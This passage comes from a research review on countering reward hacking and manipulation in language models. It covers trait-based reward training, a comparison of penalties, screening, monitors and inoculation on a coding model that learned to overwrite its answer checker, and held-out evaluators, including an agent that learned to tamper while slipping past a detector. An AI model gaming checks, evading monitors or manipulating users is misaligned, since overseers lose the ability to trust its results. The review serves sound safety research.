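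The resulting model did better than a model trained only on standard data with the same amount of computing on 44 of 53 evaluations not used in training. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for multiple comparisons, 30 of the improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant. The model improved on a public test of sycophancy, and its score on a test of unhealthy emotional reliance rose from 0.825 to 1.000.

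A control run shows that the reward mattered, not just the new conversations. Rewarding beneficial traits significantly improved results on seven of ten representative evaluations, while rewarding general helpfulness on the same conversations significantly improved none. Another model, trained to show beneficial traits only in health conversations, still did better on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, including tests of deception and cheating on code.

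The model's refusal rate also rose, from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat and by 33 percentage points in the evaluations of emotional reliance, where a refusal may sometimes be the right answer. The model still improved on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers compared only prompts that both models had answered, so refusals don't explain all of the improvement. Its scores did not fall on the tests of science, mathematics, programming and instruction-following.

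Jagadeesh and colleagues considered whether the model had just become better at recognising tests. Sixteen of the evaluations used data from real use of OpenAI's products. The model improved on 14 of these, and its average gain across all 16 was 3.6 points. The average gain on the other 37 evaluations must have been about 11.5 points. The difference could mean that recognising tests accounts for part of the improvement, or that the model had less room to improve on ordinary conversations.

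Training for traits can create an incentive to display them. For instance, if the criteria reward admitting uncertainty, a model may learn to do so whether or not it has reason to doubt its answer. The wide range of traits and fields makes any single trick less useful, and the gains on independent tests suggest that the model learned more than phrases that score well.

The improvements also held up fairly well against attempts to make the models behave harmfully. When a prompt told the models to give bad medical advice, the baseline's average score on five health evaluations fell by 0.25, compared with 0.12 for the model trained on beneficial traits. The trait-trained model also declined less in a test of harmful fine-tuning, but its comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so the traits may not have been the cause. Neither test rewarded the model for pleasing gameable users,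 so it is unclear whether the improvements would survive a direct reward for the opposite behaviour, which overcame Khursheed and colleagues' character training.

### Interventions compared on one task

In December 2025, researchers compared several interventions on the same coding task. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to solve programming problems, but left a loophole that let it replace the function checking its answers. Before training, the model almost never tried this. After training without any intervention, it used the loophole on 79% of test problems.

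The researchers tried responding to suspected cheating with either a penalty, which took away the reward for a correct answer, or screening, which discarded the example. They combined each response with different monitors, and separately tried inoculation prompts. They ran every version three times.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Penalty with a perfect monitor | Almost no cheating |
| Screening with a perfect monitor | 0.9% cheating |
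| Penalty with a probe, about 80% accurate in training | No cheating |
| Penalty with a simulated monitor, 90% accurate | 15% cheating on average, with one run of three learning to cheat |
| Screening with a language model as judge, about 50% accurate | Two runs of three learned to cheat |
| Inoculation prompts | Partial protection that varied widely between runs |

With a perfect monitor, screening removed every successful cheat, but cheating still rose slowly. The model kept trying to replace the checking function in answers that were correct anyway, and screening let those answers through. Williams and colleagues suspected something similar in their filtered therapy model. Penalties worked better because they pushed the model away from cheating instead of just withholding examples of it.

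The size of the penalty also mattered. A correct answer earned 3.5 and a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.5. An undetected cheat earned the same as a correct answer, and the penalty of 3 reduced a detected cheat to 0.5, the same as an honest wrong answer. If the monitor catches 90% of cheats, cheating earns 0.8 on average, which is more than an honest wrong answer. At that detection rate, a penalty above about 3.3 would make cheating earn less. But inaccurate monitors also penalise honest work, and both responses reduced coding performance when the monitor was poor.

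Inoculation was less reliable here than in the supervised experiments, and the prompt that protected best reduced coding performance the most. A prompt that invites cheating makes the model cheat more often during reinforcement learning, which leaves it fewer honest solutions to learn from. MacDiarmid and colleagues had used a similar prompt only to stop cheating from leading to broader misalignment, an effect the comparison on Qwen3-4B did not test.

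None of these interventions was tested on a person whom the model could manipulate. Uesato and colleagues compared their methods on a game, and Farquhar, Varma and colleagues used tasks involving programming, loans and a grid of movable boxes. Jagadeesh and colleagues measured sycophancy and emotional reliance, but made comparisons with standard training and a different reward, not with the other countermeasures. Liang and colleagues tested deception of real customers, but compared hindsight only with immediate feedback. Williams and colleagues compared safety data and several filters on manipulative models, using simulated users. Their therapy and booking settings would suit a comparison of hindsight, decoupled approval, inoculation and training for traits.

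### Keeping some evaluators out of training

Whichever method developers choose, they need to check it with a test the model has not been trained to pass. For example, Uesato and colleagues trained a detector to recognise tampering in their apple game, and it caught every tampering episode by an agent that had not trained against it. They then used the detector to penalise a new agent and to end any episode in which it suspected tampering. The new agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% of all episodes it tampered without triggering the detector.

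A developer could instead use such a detector only to decide whether to release a model. The model then cannot learn from the detector's mistakes during training, although the detector can still miss kinds of tampering it never learned to recognise. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria to multiply.

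The drawback is that developers have to give up a useful training signal, and they may still use it indirectly. If a developer keeps changing the training until a model passes the final test, the test selects models much as best-of-N selects answers. Suppose a manipulative model has a 10% chance of passing. If the developer tries ten such models, there is about a 65% chance that at least one passes. Recording every attempt and replacing frequently used tests would limit this problem. These steps would also help with the release tests that OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o update, since a test that can block a launch gives developers a strong reason to keep trying until a model passes.

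Held-out evaluators also need information that the training evaluators lacked. The 200 shoppers in the study by Liang and colleagues took no part in training, yet their first ratings barely distinguished the deceptive chatbot from the honest one. A clear difference in ratings appeared only after buyers learned what they had bought.
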